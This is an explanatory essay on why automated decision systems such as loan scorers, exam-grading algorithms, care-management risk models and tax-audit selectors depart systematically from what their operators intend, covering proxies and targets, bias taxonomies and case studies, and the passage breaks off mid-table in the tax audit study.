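# Why automated systems systematically depart from what their operators intend

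## What divergence from intention means

An automated decision system is software that produces a decision, score, ranking or recommendation about a case. Banks use such systems to price loans, tax offices use them to pick returns for inspection, and employers use them to sort job applications. Some systems follow rules that people wrote. Others apply a model, a formula whose numbers a computer has fitted to past cases, and many do both. The organisation that uses a system is its operator, which may have built the software itself or bought it from a developer.

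Software can count as making a decision even when a person makes the final choice. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a federal department is subject to Canada's rules on automated decisions even if the software only gives a score or a summary to the officer who decides. The rules cover fixed-rule systems as well as advanced AI, but they leave out plain calculations and criteria that come straight from legislation. Calculations can also go wrong. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which involved little else, raised false welfare debts by averaging people's yearly income.

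All these systems make mistakes. Many are scattered, so that one applicant gets a slightly better offer than she should and the next gets a slightly worse one. Others go in the same direction whenever the same kind of case comes up, although nobody asked for that, and they add up because nothing offsets them.

### One loan application, step by step

Suppose a bank wants to lend to creditworthy people. Its records don't contain creditworthiness, so someone has to choose a quantity that they do contain. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) gives a typical choice, the probability that an applicant misses a payment. That probability is the target, the quantity the system is built to predict. It is also a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something the bank cannot measure directly.

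Next come the data. For each past loan the bank holds some features, which are recorded inputs such as income or credit history, and a label, which is the recorded answer: 1 if the borrower missed a payment, 0 if not. Together these past cases are the training data. Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020), in *Bias in Machine Learning*, also use a bank loan to explain what happens then. Training is a search through a family of formulas *f* for the one with the smallest total error, and the loss function defines what counts as error. The most common one is

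L(*f*) = Σ (*f*(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

where xᵢ stands for the features of past borrower *i* and yᵢ for the label. A formula that puts the risk at 0.1 for someone who paid on time adds 0.01 to the sum. One that puts it at 0.9 for the same person adds 0.81. Nothing enters the sum except what the bank recorded, so a wrong label pulls on the formula exactly as hard as a right one.

A new applicant arrives, and the model gives her a risk score of 0.12. The bank has set a threshold, the score above which the system acts, in this case by recommending refusal. If the bank gains 100 on a loan that goes well and loses 900 on one that goes badly, it breaks even at a risk of 0.10, so that would be a sensible threshold. Her score is higher, so the system recommends refusal. A loan officer then opens her file, sees that the one late payment on it was another bank's error, and approves the loan.

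If the officer had followed the software and the applicant was a good payer, the refusal would have been a false positive. The false positive rate is the share of good payers the system would turn away or, more generally, the share of cases it should leave alone that it flags instead. The bank will seldom learn which refused applicants were good payers, because they leave no repayment record, and its next model will train only on people the current one let through. This is a feedback loop, a process in which a system's decisions shape the data it later learns from. The applicants may also change. For example, a bank may apply a model fitted to loans from a boom to people borrowing in a slump. Such a difference between the cases a system was built on and the cases it now handles is called distribution shift. An operator or an outsider usually has to carry out an audit, a planned examination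 of the system's behaviour, to find either problem.

The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* sets out allegations about the student-loan company Earnest, which denies them. The company settled for $2.5 million in July 2025, according to DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025). Earnest's process began with "knockout rules" that declined some people outright. Its early refinancing model was a scorecard for which staff picked the variables and weights they thought would predict default. Until 2018, underwriters could override the score, with no written policy on when to do so, and a single manual adjustment could move an application across the threshold. The Attorney General alleges that applicants with similar finances sometimes got different decisions, and that Earnest later designed another model at least partly to replicate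 those decisions. If so, the company measured the later model at least partly against its underwriters' discretionary choices.

### A formula for it

An output is wrong if it differs from the intended output for that case, which is what the operator would want the system to produce if the operator knew the relevant facts. For example, a bank that refuses someone because of a false entry in her file does, in a sense, want to refuse her, but it wouldn't if it knew the entry was false.

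For a kind of case *x*, systematic divergence is then

d(x) = average output for x − intended output for x

Averaging cancels errors that fall evenly on both sides, so d(x) is nonzero only when the errors for that kind of case tend in one direction.

Suppose a welfare agency owes each claimant 200 a week. Its software pays an average of 220 to claimants in group A and 180 to those in group B, and the groups are the same size. Then d(A) = +20 and d(B) = −20, so the average divergence across all claimants is ½ × 20 + ½ × (−20) = 0. An accountant who checks total spending will find no error, even though the typical claimant in either group gets the wrong amount.

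The result depends on how we sort the cases. If we sort the same claimants by month of birth, each month will contain roughly as many from A as from B, so every month will look fine. The formula doesn't show which division is right. Someone has to suspect that A and B differ and to have recorded which claimants belong to each.

Random error has its own place in the arithmetic. Write the error in a single case as (output − average output) + (average output − intended output), square it, and average over many cases of the same kind. The cross term vanishes, because deviations from an average sum to zero, which leaves

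average squared error = d(x)² + variance

where variance measures the scatter of outputs around their own average. If payments to group A scatter with a variance of 25, the average squared error there is 400 + 25 = 425, nearly all of it systematic.

Averaging repeated answers to a question reduces the variance but not the systematic error, which every answer shares. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) collected 320 answers from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, to each question in a science benchmark, and then averaged the answers in batches of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the batch size, while the systematic error did not change.

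### A glitch, a clock and a surname

In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), the computer scientist Batya Friedman and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum distinguish error from unfairness using an imaginary automated credit adviser. If a random glitch alters one applicant's credit record and lowers her rating, and she happens to have an ethnic surname, she has suffered an injustice. But the glitch could have hit anyone, and she would be no more likely than others to be the victim if it happened again. Friedman and Nissenbaum therefore call this random error and do not consider the system biased.

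Their example of an error that is systematic without being unfair comes from the 1991 Gulf War. The Patriot, an American air-defence system, tracked an incoming missile by predicting the patch of sky where its radar should look next, the so-called range gate. To do so it needed the time. Its computer counted time in whole tenths of a second and then converted the count into a decimal number, using registers only 24 bits long, and the conversion lost a little precision. The loss grew with the time since the machine was last switched on. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by the audit office of the US Congress, gives the size of it:

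| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Here the kind of case, x, is a running time of *h* hours, the intended output is the true time, and d(x) is about −0.0034 × *h* seconds. After roughly 20 hours, the target fell outside the range gate. The designers had expected a mobile unit to run for only a few hours in one place, too short a time for the error to matter much. On 25 February 1991, a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia had been running for more than 100 hours. It failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which struck a barracks and killed 28 Americans.

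The regularity of the error also made it easy to predict and remove. Switching the system off and on took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. Two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli data showing that the range gate shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. GAO worked out that anyone could have extrapolated the 20-hour limit from this data. Army officials warned users about "very long run times" but gave no number, because they presumed that nobody ran a battery for that long. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

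An automated credit adviser that repeatedly gives poor ratings to people with ethnic surnames is making a systematic error. The error is also unfair, because a surname has no bearing on whether someone pays. An adviser that gives poor ratings to people who consistently fail to pay their bills is just as systematic, but Friedman and Nissenbaum don't consider it biased, since a lender has good reason to avoid such customers.

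They reserve the word "bias" for cases like the surnames. Statisticians use it for any systematic divergence. This wider sense is useful because it also covers the clock, and the surname case can then be called unfair bias. Hellström and colleagues' survey of the word's uses also includes "inductive bias", a preference for some formulas over others without which no machine learning could work.

### Whose intention counts

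Hägele and colleagues point out that bias exists only relative to a target. In practice, there are several possible targets. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) distinguish between the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (what the designer writes down) and the revealed specification (what the system does). In one of their examples, managers want staff to understand a topic, so they order everyone to attend a yearly training session, and the staff sit through it but mostly ignore it.

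Divergence therefore splits in two:

d(x) = (average output − specified output) + (specified output − intended output)

Hägele and colleagues divide the bias of language models in the same way, into a failure to meet the training objective and a failure of that objective to match the intended one. These two failures can cancel each other out. For example, a lending rule that is too strict may give the right results for years because the program applies it too loosely. If an engineer then fixes the program, it will start rejecting loans it should approve.

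Whether a system does what its operator intends is a poor guide to whether it should do it. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe "financial-aid leveraging", in which a university predicts how large a discount it will take to attract each applicant. A college can come out $240,000 ahead over four years by splitting one needy student's $20,000 scholarship among four wealthier applicants, who pay the rest of their fees. If that is what the college wanted, the divergence d(x) is zero, even though an equally qualified poorer student has lost her place.

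The law may also require something different from what the operator intends. Until June 2023, Earnest's knockout rules rejected any applicant without at least a green card, before any assessment of ability to repay. The rule appears to have done what the company intended, but the Massachusetts Attorney General alleges that it risked disadvantaging people by national origin, in breach of federal credit law.

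Critics of the phrase "algorithmic bias" have cases like these in mind. In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Abeba Birhane reports their complaint that the term makes harms look like accidental side effects when they are products of oppressive systems. This is a valid objection to treating d(x) as a measure of harm, because d(x) measures distance from what the operator wanted and is zero when the operator wanted the harm that occurred.

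Unlike the operators discussed so far, some never settle what they intend. Passi and Barocas spent six months with a corporate data science team and followed one project at a firm they call CarCorp, which sells car dealers the details of people with poor credit who want to buy on finance. The project's goal was to improve the "quality" of these leads, which came to mean that a particular dealer would finance the person. Too few dealers shared their decisions, so the team turned to credit scores. Market wisdom held that approval became much more likely above 500, so the team defined a good lead as a person with a score over 500. By that definition, someone with a score of 480 was a bad lead even if a dealer would happily finance her, and the company never settled which definition it meant. The models did barely better than chance on people near the threshold, and the company halted the project.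 By then a business analyst was explaining the failure as a difficulty in sorting low credit scores, with no mention of the original goal.

Intentions can also be clear but incompatible. In 2020, after ministers cancelled school exams because of Covid, governments in all four UK nations directed their exam regulators to oversee substitute grading, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*. In England, the education department wanted the spread of grades to resemble that of earlier years. The regulator, Ofqual, also had statutory duties to keep grades valid, hold standards steady and command public confidence. Ofqual's algorithm lowered nearly 40 per cent of A-level marks, and within days the government let pupils use their teachers' estimates if these were higher, according to The Independent's *‘Worst-case scenario’*.

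Roger Taylor, then Ofqual's chair, gave MPs a numerical example of the conflict in evidence published in the House of Commons Education Committee's *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children's services* (2020). In his example, 1,000 students each have an 80 per cent chance of an A, so in a normal year about 200 of them would miss it. The algorithm would award 800 As, which is right if the intention is to reproduce a normal year, but 200 too few if it is to give each student the grade she would most probably have earned. Taylor said the mistake was "to believe that this would ever be acceptable to the public". He later told FE Week's *The Interview Roger Taylor* that producing grades that were accurate, free of inflation and publicly acceptable had been "an unsolvable problem".

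At the same hearing, the House of Commons Education Committee and Ofqual argued about unfairness. The committee's chair cited official figures for grades C and above, according to which moderation had cut poorer pupils' results by 10.42 per cent and better-off pupils' by 8.34 per cent. Michelle Meadows of Ofqual replied that changes in the final grades of different social groups were much like those in previous years. Both can be right, because the committee was comparing the algorithm's grades with teachers' estimates and Ofqual was comparing them with past results.

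## How the sources have been classified

A medical researcher trains a model on past patients' records to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses more of them in women than in men. She suspects that the records include too few women having heart attacks, so she adds more of these women's records and retrains the model, and its results for women improve. A co-worker who is hiring lab technicians uses a model that predicts from a résumé how suitable a candidate is. The model learned from ratings that people gave earlier candidates, and it picks far fewer women than men. He adds many more women's résumés and retrains it, but it still picks far fewer women than men.

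Suresh and Guttag (2021) invented these two colleagues in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* to show that one symptom can have different causes. The heart-attack model had too few examples. The hiring model had plenty, but its labels were quality ratings by people who rated women differently. If raters take 10 points off every woman's score, the women's average is 10 points too low whether there are 100 résumés or 10,000. More data of the same kind reduces only the random error in that average.

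Anyone who wants to repair a system needs to know where its error came from. Researchers have listed possible sources since the 1990s, but their lists differ, mostly because they classify the sources by different criteria.

### By origin

Friedman and Nissenbaum's 1996 paper draws on 17 computer systems from fields such as banking, medicine and law, and sorts unfair bias by its origin. Preexisting bias comes from institutions and attitudes older than the software, as when a lender has its distrust of certain surnames written into the rules. Technical bias comes from the design itself. The paper's example is a program that lines up planes for take-off in alphabetical order of airline, so that the same companies always wait. Emergent bias appears only in use, when the users or the society around them differ from what the designers expected. For example, a cash machine with long written instructions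 works badly in a neighbourhood where many people cannot read.

NIST's *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a report from the US standards agency, also sorts bias by origin. It starts from the statistical meaning of bias, argues that this meaning misses much of the risk, and adds systemic and human bias to statistical and computational bias. According to Digital Watch's *Socio-technical approach is needed to mitigate bias in AI, NIST report argues*, systemic bias comes from institutions that operate in ways that disadvantage certain groups, and human bias can come from how people fill in missing information, such as by guessing someone's character from their neighbourhood.

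Knowing where a problem originated helps settle who is responsible. It helps an engineer less, because the same prejudice can enter a system in several ways, each needing a different fix. For example, a bank's distrust of applicants with a certain surname could enter through a written rule, through past decisions used as training labels, or through loan officers who override the score.

### By the standard of comparison

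*Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) defines bias simply as deviation from a standard, so a claim of bias has to specify the standard. An estimate can deviate from a statistical standard, such as the true average in a population, and a decision can deviate from a legal or moral one. These standards can conflict. If young men cause more car accidents than young women and the law forbids insurers to price by sex, a premium that ignores sex meets the legal standard but is systematically too low for young men by the statistical one.

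The formula for d(x) has the same structure, with the intended output as the standard. Danks and London's wider definition is useful because an operator, a regulator and an applicant can each apply it and get different answers without any of them making a mistake. Its drawback is that "the system is biased" is very vague until the speaker names the standard.

Danks and London list five sources: the training data, the choice of which information the algorithm uses or ignores, the way it processes that information, the use of the algorithm in a setting it was not meant for, and the misreading of its output. A developer can correct some of these by adjusting the algorithm. For others, they argue, the correction has to come from whoever uses the results, which may be a person or another machine.

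### By the step at which the error enters

Suresh and Guttag give the most detailed account of the steps, and they put it in symbols. Let X stand for the things about a person that really matter to a decision and Y for the true answer, say, whether she is a good technician. Nobody can feed X and Y to a computer. What happens instead is a chain of operations:

- *s* draws a sample from the population;
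- *r* turns X into recorded features X′, and *t* turns Y into recorded labels Y′;
- *f* is the function that training produces, which predicts Y′ from X′;
- *k* computes how well *f* does on test data;
- *h* takes the prediction, together with whatever else is known about the case, and produces the decision.

The ideal function would go from X to Y. The actual one goes from X′ to Y′, and it has seen only the sample. Suresh and Guttag attach seven sources of harm to this chain, and call each of them a "bias":

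| Their name | Step | What goes wrong | One of their examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | X and Y themselves | Accurate data reflect a world nobody wants to reproduce | Texts associate "nurse" with women |
| Representation | *s*, or the choice of population | Some kinds of case are rare or missing | About 45% of the images in ImageNet, a large photo collection, come from the US and 1% from China |
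| Measurement | *r* and *t* | The record is a poor stand-in, often worse for some groups | Arrests stand in for crimes |
| Aggregation | *f* | One formula covers groups that need different ones | General language tools misread the slang of gang-involved teenagers in Chicago |
| Learning | the objective behind *f* | Training gives up accuracy on some cases for another goal | Shrinking a model costs most on rare cases |
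| Evaluation | *k*, or the test data | The test does not resemble the people the system will meet | Dark-skinned women make up 7.4% and 4.4% of two common face benchmarks |
| Deployment | *h* | People use the output for something else | Judges use a crime-risk score to set the length of a sentence |

In this notation, both colleagues in the hospital story changed *s*, but only her problem lay there, while his lay in *t*. Someone who adjusts only the sample assumes that the features and labels are acceptable. Someone who redesigns the labels when part of the population is missing wrongly assumes that the sample is acceptable. Suresh and Guttag give no checklist of remedies because they don't want to suggest that a complete one exists.

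The last step, *h*, is easy to overlook because it often happens outside the software. Data Smart Schools' *Deb Raji on what 'algorithmic bias' is* (2021) reports that judges in Kentucky were more likely to override a recommendation to grant bail when the defendant was black than when the defendant was white, which examining the tool alone would not have revealed.

These classifications mostly describe systems that work in general but go wrong for certain people or in certain conditions. Deborah Raji, a researcher in AI accountability, and her colleagues point out in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar et al., 2022) that many systems don't work in the first place. They sort failures into impossible tasks, engineering mistakes, breakdowns after release, and false claims about what a product can do. Software meant to infer criminality from a face has an impossible task, so balancing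 its training data by sex or race would not make it work.

### Systems that look things up and remember

The older lists are based on a model that receives a case and returns a score, but many current systems do more. A retrieval-augmented system searches a store of documents before it answers, and an agent, which carries out tasks in several steps, may keep notes about the people it deals with. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) adds a source of bias for each of these two kinds of system.

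Retrieval bias arises because search tools favour material that is recent, well documented and in a widely written language. Someone who asks about a welfare benefit in Santali, an Indian language, may get an answer based on an English circular, or no answer at all. Memory bias arises when an agent draws a conclusion about someone once, such as "likely low income", and carries it into every later conversation. The agent then treats its guess as a fact, though no record ever contained it.

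These sources fit existing categories. A gap in the document store is a representation problem outside the training set, and a wrong note in an agent's memory is a wrong record. But their location matters for the repair, because retraining the model would fix neither. The operator has to check what the document store covers in the first case, and let people inspect and correct what the agent remembers in the second. *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI* (2026) makes a related argument that bias in agents depends on how skewed signals pass from perception through to planning, and not only on training data.

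These lists tend to grow. Darapaneni and colleagues say there are nine sources, the first seven from Suresh and Guttag, but their table has ten rows because it leaves out evaluation and adds labelling and feedback. *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) distinguishes 30 types of bias. There is probably no correct number, since anyone can split "measurement" into instruments, raters and proxies, and then split each of those.

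### The quarrel over data

In June 2020, researchers at Duke University released PULSE, a program that turns a pixelated picture of a face into a sharp one. It searches the faces that Nvidia's image generator StyleGAN can produce for one that would look the same when pixelated, so it does not recover the original face. When someone gave it a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, it returned a picture of a white man.

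Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, explained the result on Twitter: "ML systems are biased when data is biased." He wrote that the generator had learned mainly from white faces, and that the same system trained on photographs from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's work on AI ethics, replied that one can't reduce the harms to dataset bias. According to VentureBeat's *A deep learning pioneer’s teachable moment on AI bias*, she had just given a conference tutorial on that point.

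Andrey Kurenkov's *Lessons from the PULSE Model and Discussion* (2020), in The Gradient, collects what followed. LeCun said he had never meant that data was the only cause, and named five: the data, the features, the model's architecture, the objective and the way people deploy the system. He still held that data was the main cause in modern systems, because a neural network works out its own features from raw inputs, whereas engineers used to design features by hand and brought their preconceptions with them. He thought the most efficient remedy was to show the network each category of example equally often during training. The programmer Alex Rubinsteyn answered that this was "also an algorithmic choice", and he was right, because it changes only the training procedure, not the photographs.

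In The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020), the artist Mario Klingemann offers evidence from the program itself. He ran the same StyleGAN model on the same pixelated photo of Obama, but started the search from different random points, and got more non-white faces. He also warned against judging an algorithm by a few samples, a caution that applies to his own results too. PULSE's creators thought the dataset was the likely source of the bias but did not rule out other factors.

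El Mahdi El Mhamdi pointed to the loss function. If one trained on the whole American population, he wrote, squared error would make almost everyone look white, while absolute error might make more people look black. He may have the two effects reversed. Suppose ten faces fit the same blurred picture, seven of them light (coded 0) and three dark (coded 1). The single answer with the smallest squared error is their average, 0.3. The one with the smallest absolute error is their median, 0, which shows no trace of the darker faces. But his broader point holds, because the two loss functions gave different answers for the same ten faces.

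LeCun's Senegal example and Klingemann's experiment are compatible. LeCun's example changes the data and keeps the program, while Klingemann's experiment changes the program and keeps the data, and the faces can change in both cases. When an outcome depends on two things together, there may be no fact about which of them is "the" cause. LeCun was also right that a network's architecture has no built-in preference for one kind of face. But the architecture and the training method can handle rare examples badly, and the data determine whose faces are rare.

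Hooker (2021) argues in *Moving Beyond “Algorithmic Bias Is a Data Problem”* that remedying bias by repairing the data is expensive and requires people to know in advance which sensitive features cause the trouble and to have complete labels for those features and every proxy. Changing the model's design may be less of a burden. Even the length of training and methods that protect privacy can matter for groups with little data.

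This argument works well for heart attacks but less well for hiring. If the data include some women with heart attacks, a different training method may learn more from those cases. If the only evidence of suitability is a biased rating, no choice of model can recover what the raters failed to write down. Someone could add points back to women's scores, but would need information from outside the ratings to know how many.

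"Fix the data" can mean making a sample representative of a population or balanced across groups, and an engineer has to choose between them. As The Verge notes, a collection of faces that matched the UK population would be mostly white, and a system trained on it would do better on white faces. Suresh and Guttag, who cite LeCun's tweet, object less to its accuracy than to how it treats data as a finished object, separate from the process that produced it.

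### One system in several categories

Friedman and Nissenbaum open their paper with Sabre and Apollo, two airline reservation systems that travel agents used to find flights. American Airlines owned Sabre and United Airlines owned Apollo. In the 1980s most other airlines complained to the US Justice Department about the two companies' practices, alleging, among other things, that the systems were biased.

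The software ranked flights by sensible criteria such as total travel time, but it also favoured trips on a single airline. If a passenger flew from Phoenix to New York with American and then on to London, the system would rank American's London flight above an otherwise equal British Airways flight, although she would have to change planes and clear customs either way. This systematically disadvantaged foreign airlines with few or no flights inside the US and domestic airlines that didn't fly abroad. Each screen showed only two to five flights, and agents made 90 per cent of their bookings from the first screen.

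This bias arguably fits all three of Friedman and Nissenbaum's categories. It is preexisting if the owners wanted their own flights on top and had the programmers arrange it. It is technical insofar as a small screen forces the software to list one airline's flights after another's. One could even call it emergent if the designers had domestic connections in mind, where staying with one airline may well save trouble, and agents then used the same ranking for international trips.

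Suresh and Guttag designed their scheme for machine learning, so parts of it don't apply here, where nobody trained a model. Other parts fit well. "Same airline" is a poor measurement of convenience. Using one rule for domestic and international trips that need different treatment is aggregation. Agents who stop at the first screen turn a small difference in rank into a large difference in sales, and that happens at step *h*. For Danks and London, whether the system deviates depends on the standard. It may not deviate at all from what American wanted to sell, but it serves a travel agent looking for the best flight less well.

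Because of this overlap, removing one source of bias may leave others in place. If engineers delete the preference for a single airline, American and British Airways tie, but something still has to break the tie, and a flight in sixth place still falls off the first screen. That screen shows at most five flights, which receive 90% of bookings. If the engineers instead leave the ranking alone and fit twenty flights on a screen, the penalty for a low rank probably shrinks, but British Airways stays below American. And if the owners wanted the advantage from the start, they can look for another rule with a similar effect.

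Causes can also combine so that the remedy for one hides another. Suppose the heart-attack records contain few women, and doctors also miss 40 per cent of women's heart attacks. Among women with certain symptoms, half are having a heart attack, but only 30 per cent are recorded as having one. As the researcher adds more women's records to correct the shortage, her model's estimate converges on 30 per cent. Its measured performance may still improve, because the test records contain the same missed diagnoses.

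Near-identical cases sometimes fall under different names in different schemes. Suresh and Guttag put the hiring ratings under measurement bias. Darapaneni and colleagues use historical bias for Amazon's abandoned hiring tool, which had learned from ten years of the company's own hiring to mark down résumés containing the word "women's". Hellström and colleagues also put a bank's past loan decisions under historical bias. The name matters because it points to a remedy. "Measurement" suggests better ratings, while "historical" suggests that the records are accurate and that someone has to decide how far to depart from them.

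### Six places to look

One way to classify errors is by what someone would have to change to fix them. Six categories cover the cases so far, and they apply to both hand-written rules and trained models.

| Where the error enters | What is wrong | What has to change | Related categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | The system predicts or optimises something other than what the operator cares about | The quantity | Historical; measurement, in part; impossible tasks |
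| Data coverage | Some kinds of case are missing or rare | Which cases go in | Representation; retrieval |
| Labels and measurement | The records of the cases err in one direction | How people or instruments record them | Measurement, in part; memory |
| Rules and code | Someone wrote the wrong rule, or the program fails to carry out the right one | The rule or the program | Technical |
| Training | The method sacrifices some cases to do better elsewhere | The loss function, the type of model or its settings | Aggregation; learning |
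| Use | A threshold, the people involved or new conditions turn a usable output into a wrong decision | The threshold, the procedure or the place of use | Deployment; emergent; transfer to a new setting |

The hardest sources to tell apart are the choice of target and the labels. One test is whether a careful, impartial person recording the same quantity would have written down something else. An impartial rater would have given the women in the hiring example higher marks, so those labels are wrong. An impartial clerk at Amazon would have recorded the same hires, so those labels are accurate. The target was the mistake, because the system predicted who got hired when the aim was to find out who should be. Arrest data also has a target problem, because even a completely accurate list of arrests differs from a list of crimes.

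The table has no row for historical bias because past injustice reaches a system through another source, usually the target or the labels, and that is where someone can intervene. Evaluation has no row either, because a poor test can lead a developer to pick the worse of two models, but the fault it fails to detect has another source.

An error may belong in more than one row. Sabre's ranking belongs under rules and code, and its first screen under use. The Patriot's clock also belongs in both rows, under rules and code for its rounding error and under use for its long running times.

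## Predicting or optimising the wrong quantity

A hospital that wants to help its sickest patients needs a proxy for how sick they are, just as the bank needed one for creditworthiness. Even if a model predicts that proxy perfectly, the hospital can still help the wrong people.

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a company that, when hiring, defines a good employee as someone who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, this definition puts them at a disadvantage even when they outperform their colleagues in other ways. The problem is the choice of target, and it remains even if the attendance records are accurate.

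### From a wish to a number

Many US health systems run high-risk care management programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so software ranks the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes how developers turn the goal of helping these patients into a number that can be used to rank them.

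The health system wants to give places in the programme to the patients who would benefit most. Nobody can look up that benefit, because it depends on how each patient would fare with and without the programme. The health system reasonably assumes that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, so it tries to predict need instead. Need has no single measure, but insurers record what every patient's care costs, and sick people usually cost more. So developers reasonably train the model to predict next year's medical bill instead.

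Let Q(x) stand for the quantity the operator really cares about, averaged over a kind of case *x*, and T(x) for the target on the same scale. Then

T(x) = Q(x) + e(x)

where e(x) is the error that comes from the choice of target. For a model that predicts its target perfectly, the systematic divergence d(x) is equal to e(x), however much data the model has.

If e(x) is the same for everyone, it does no harm to a ranking, since adding $1,000 to every patient's expected bill leaves the patients in the same order. The order can change when e(x) differs between kinds of case. Suppose a programme has two places and three candidates:

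| Patient | Chronic conditions | Total cost | Part of it from emergencies and hospital stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | $12,000 | $2,000 |
| Ben | 4 | $7,000 | $5,000 |
| Carla | 3 | $9,000 | $1,000 |

Ana and Ben are equally ill. Ana lives near a clinic and sees specialists regularly. Ben lives far from one, cannot easily leave work, and tends to get treatment only once he needs an ambulance. Suppose next year's bills will be the same as last year's and the model predicts them to the dollar.

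If the target is total cost, the order is Ana, Carla, Ben, and Ben misses out although he is sicker than Carla. If the target is emergency and hospital costs, the order is Ben, Ana, Carla. If it is the number of conditions, Ana and Ben tie and both get in. If proper treatment costs $3,000 per condition, e(x) is zero for Ana and Carla and −$5,000 for Ben.

### The care-management study

Obermeyer and colleagues found this pattern in software that hospitals were already using. Outside researchers seldom get to see how such products work, because manufacturers keep the details private. This team worked with a large academic hospital that used one, and obtained its primary care patients' risk scores for 2013 to 2015, the insurance data used to calculate them, and the patients' later bills and medical records. The sample had 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically put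 forward patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

At the 97th percentile of the model's score, black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function than white patients with the same score. Yet the model predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among the 5 per cent of patients with the highest scores, care went on to cost $35,541 for black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

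The model that Obermeyer and colleagues studied predicted spending, as its developers had specified, and did not use race as an input. Spending understated black patients' illness, because they cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of coverage cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several other reasons, including transport, the demands of jobs and child care, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat black patients. Black patients also had less inpatient surgery and specialist care, but more emergency visits and dialysis.

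To find out how much the target mattered, the team trained three new models on the hospital's data, using the same features and training method but a different target for each. They tested the models on patients they had left out of training. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients each model ranked highest.

| Target | Black patients among them | Their share of all costs | Their share of avoidable costs | Their share of active chronic conditions |
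|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the proportion of black patients above the cut-off. The paper's abstract reports a larger rise, from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, but the 46.5 per cent came from a separate exercise, not from a model. The researchers took the original scores and replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill.

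Doctors made the final decisions about enrolment but did little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled, and would have made up 18.3 per cent if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores.

The programmes are partly meant to save money, but that is a weak defence of the manufacturer's choice to predict total cost. They save money mainly by preventing medical crises, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. A hospital that cared only about its budget would therefore have reason to predict avoidable cost instead, and the model trained on total cost is worse at finding it than the one trained on avoidable cost (18.7 per cent against 21.5).

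The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their study. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found that black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with equal scores. The two sides then changed only the model's target, to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. This cut the excess to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84 per cent. They continued to work together, with the researchers unpaid, in the hope of putting better targets into a later version of the product.

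### The tax audit study

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a small proportion of tax returns to check whether taxpayers have reported correctly. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined 148 million returns for 2014 and about 780,000 audits. The IRS doesn't record race, so they estimated it from names and addresses. The agency had audited black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else.

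Much of the gap arose among claimants of the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers that is larger for families with children. The IRS audited 3.00 per cent of black claimants and 1.04 per cent of others. Software selects most of these returns for audit, again without using race.

Black claimants underreported more tax on average, but the IRS also audited them at a higher rate than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts. Elzayn and colleagues therefore examined the objective of the selection software. According to public documents, the main program looks for people who claim credits they aren't entitled to, though it could instead look for unpaid tax of every kind.

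Comparing the two objectives requires tax returns for which the true amounts are known. The IRS has some because it also audits a random sample of taxpayers almost line by line for research. The researchers had nearly 72,000 of these audits. Using those of EITC claimants, they simulated four ways of choosing whom to audit, keeping the overall audit rate at its actual level of about 1.45 per cent. Two used the true amounts, which no tax office could know in advance, and two used a model's predictions.

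| How returns are chosen | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underreporting found per return |
|---|---|---|---|
| True total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| True credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |

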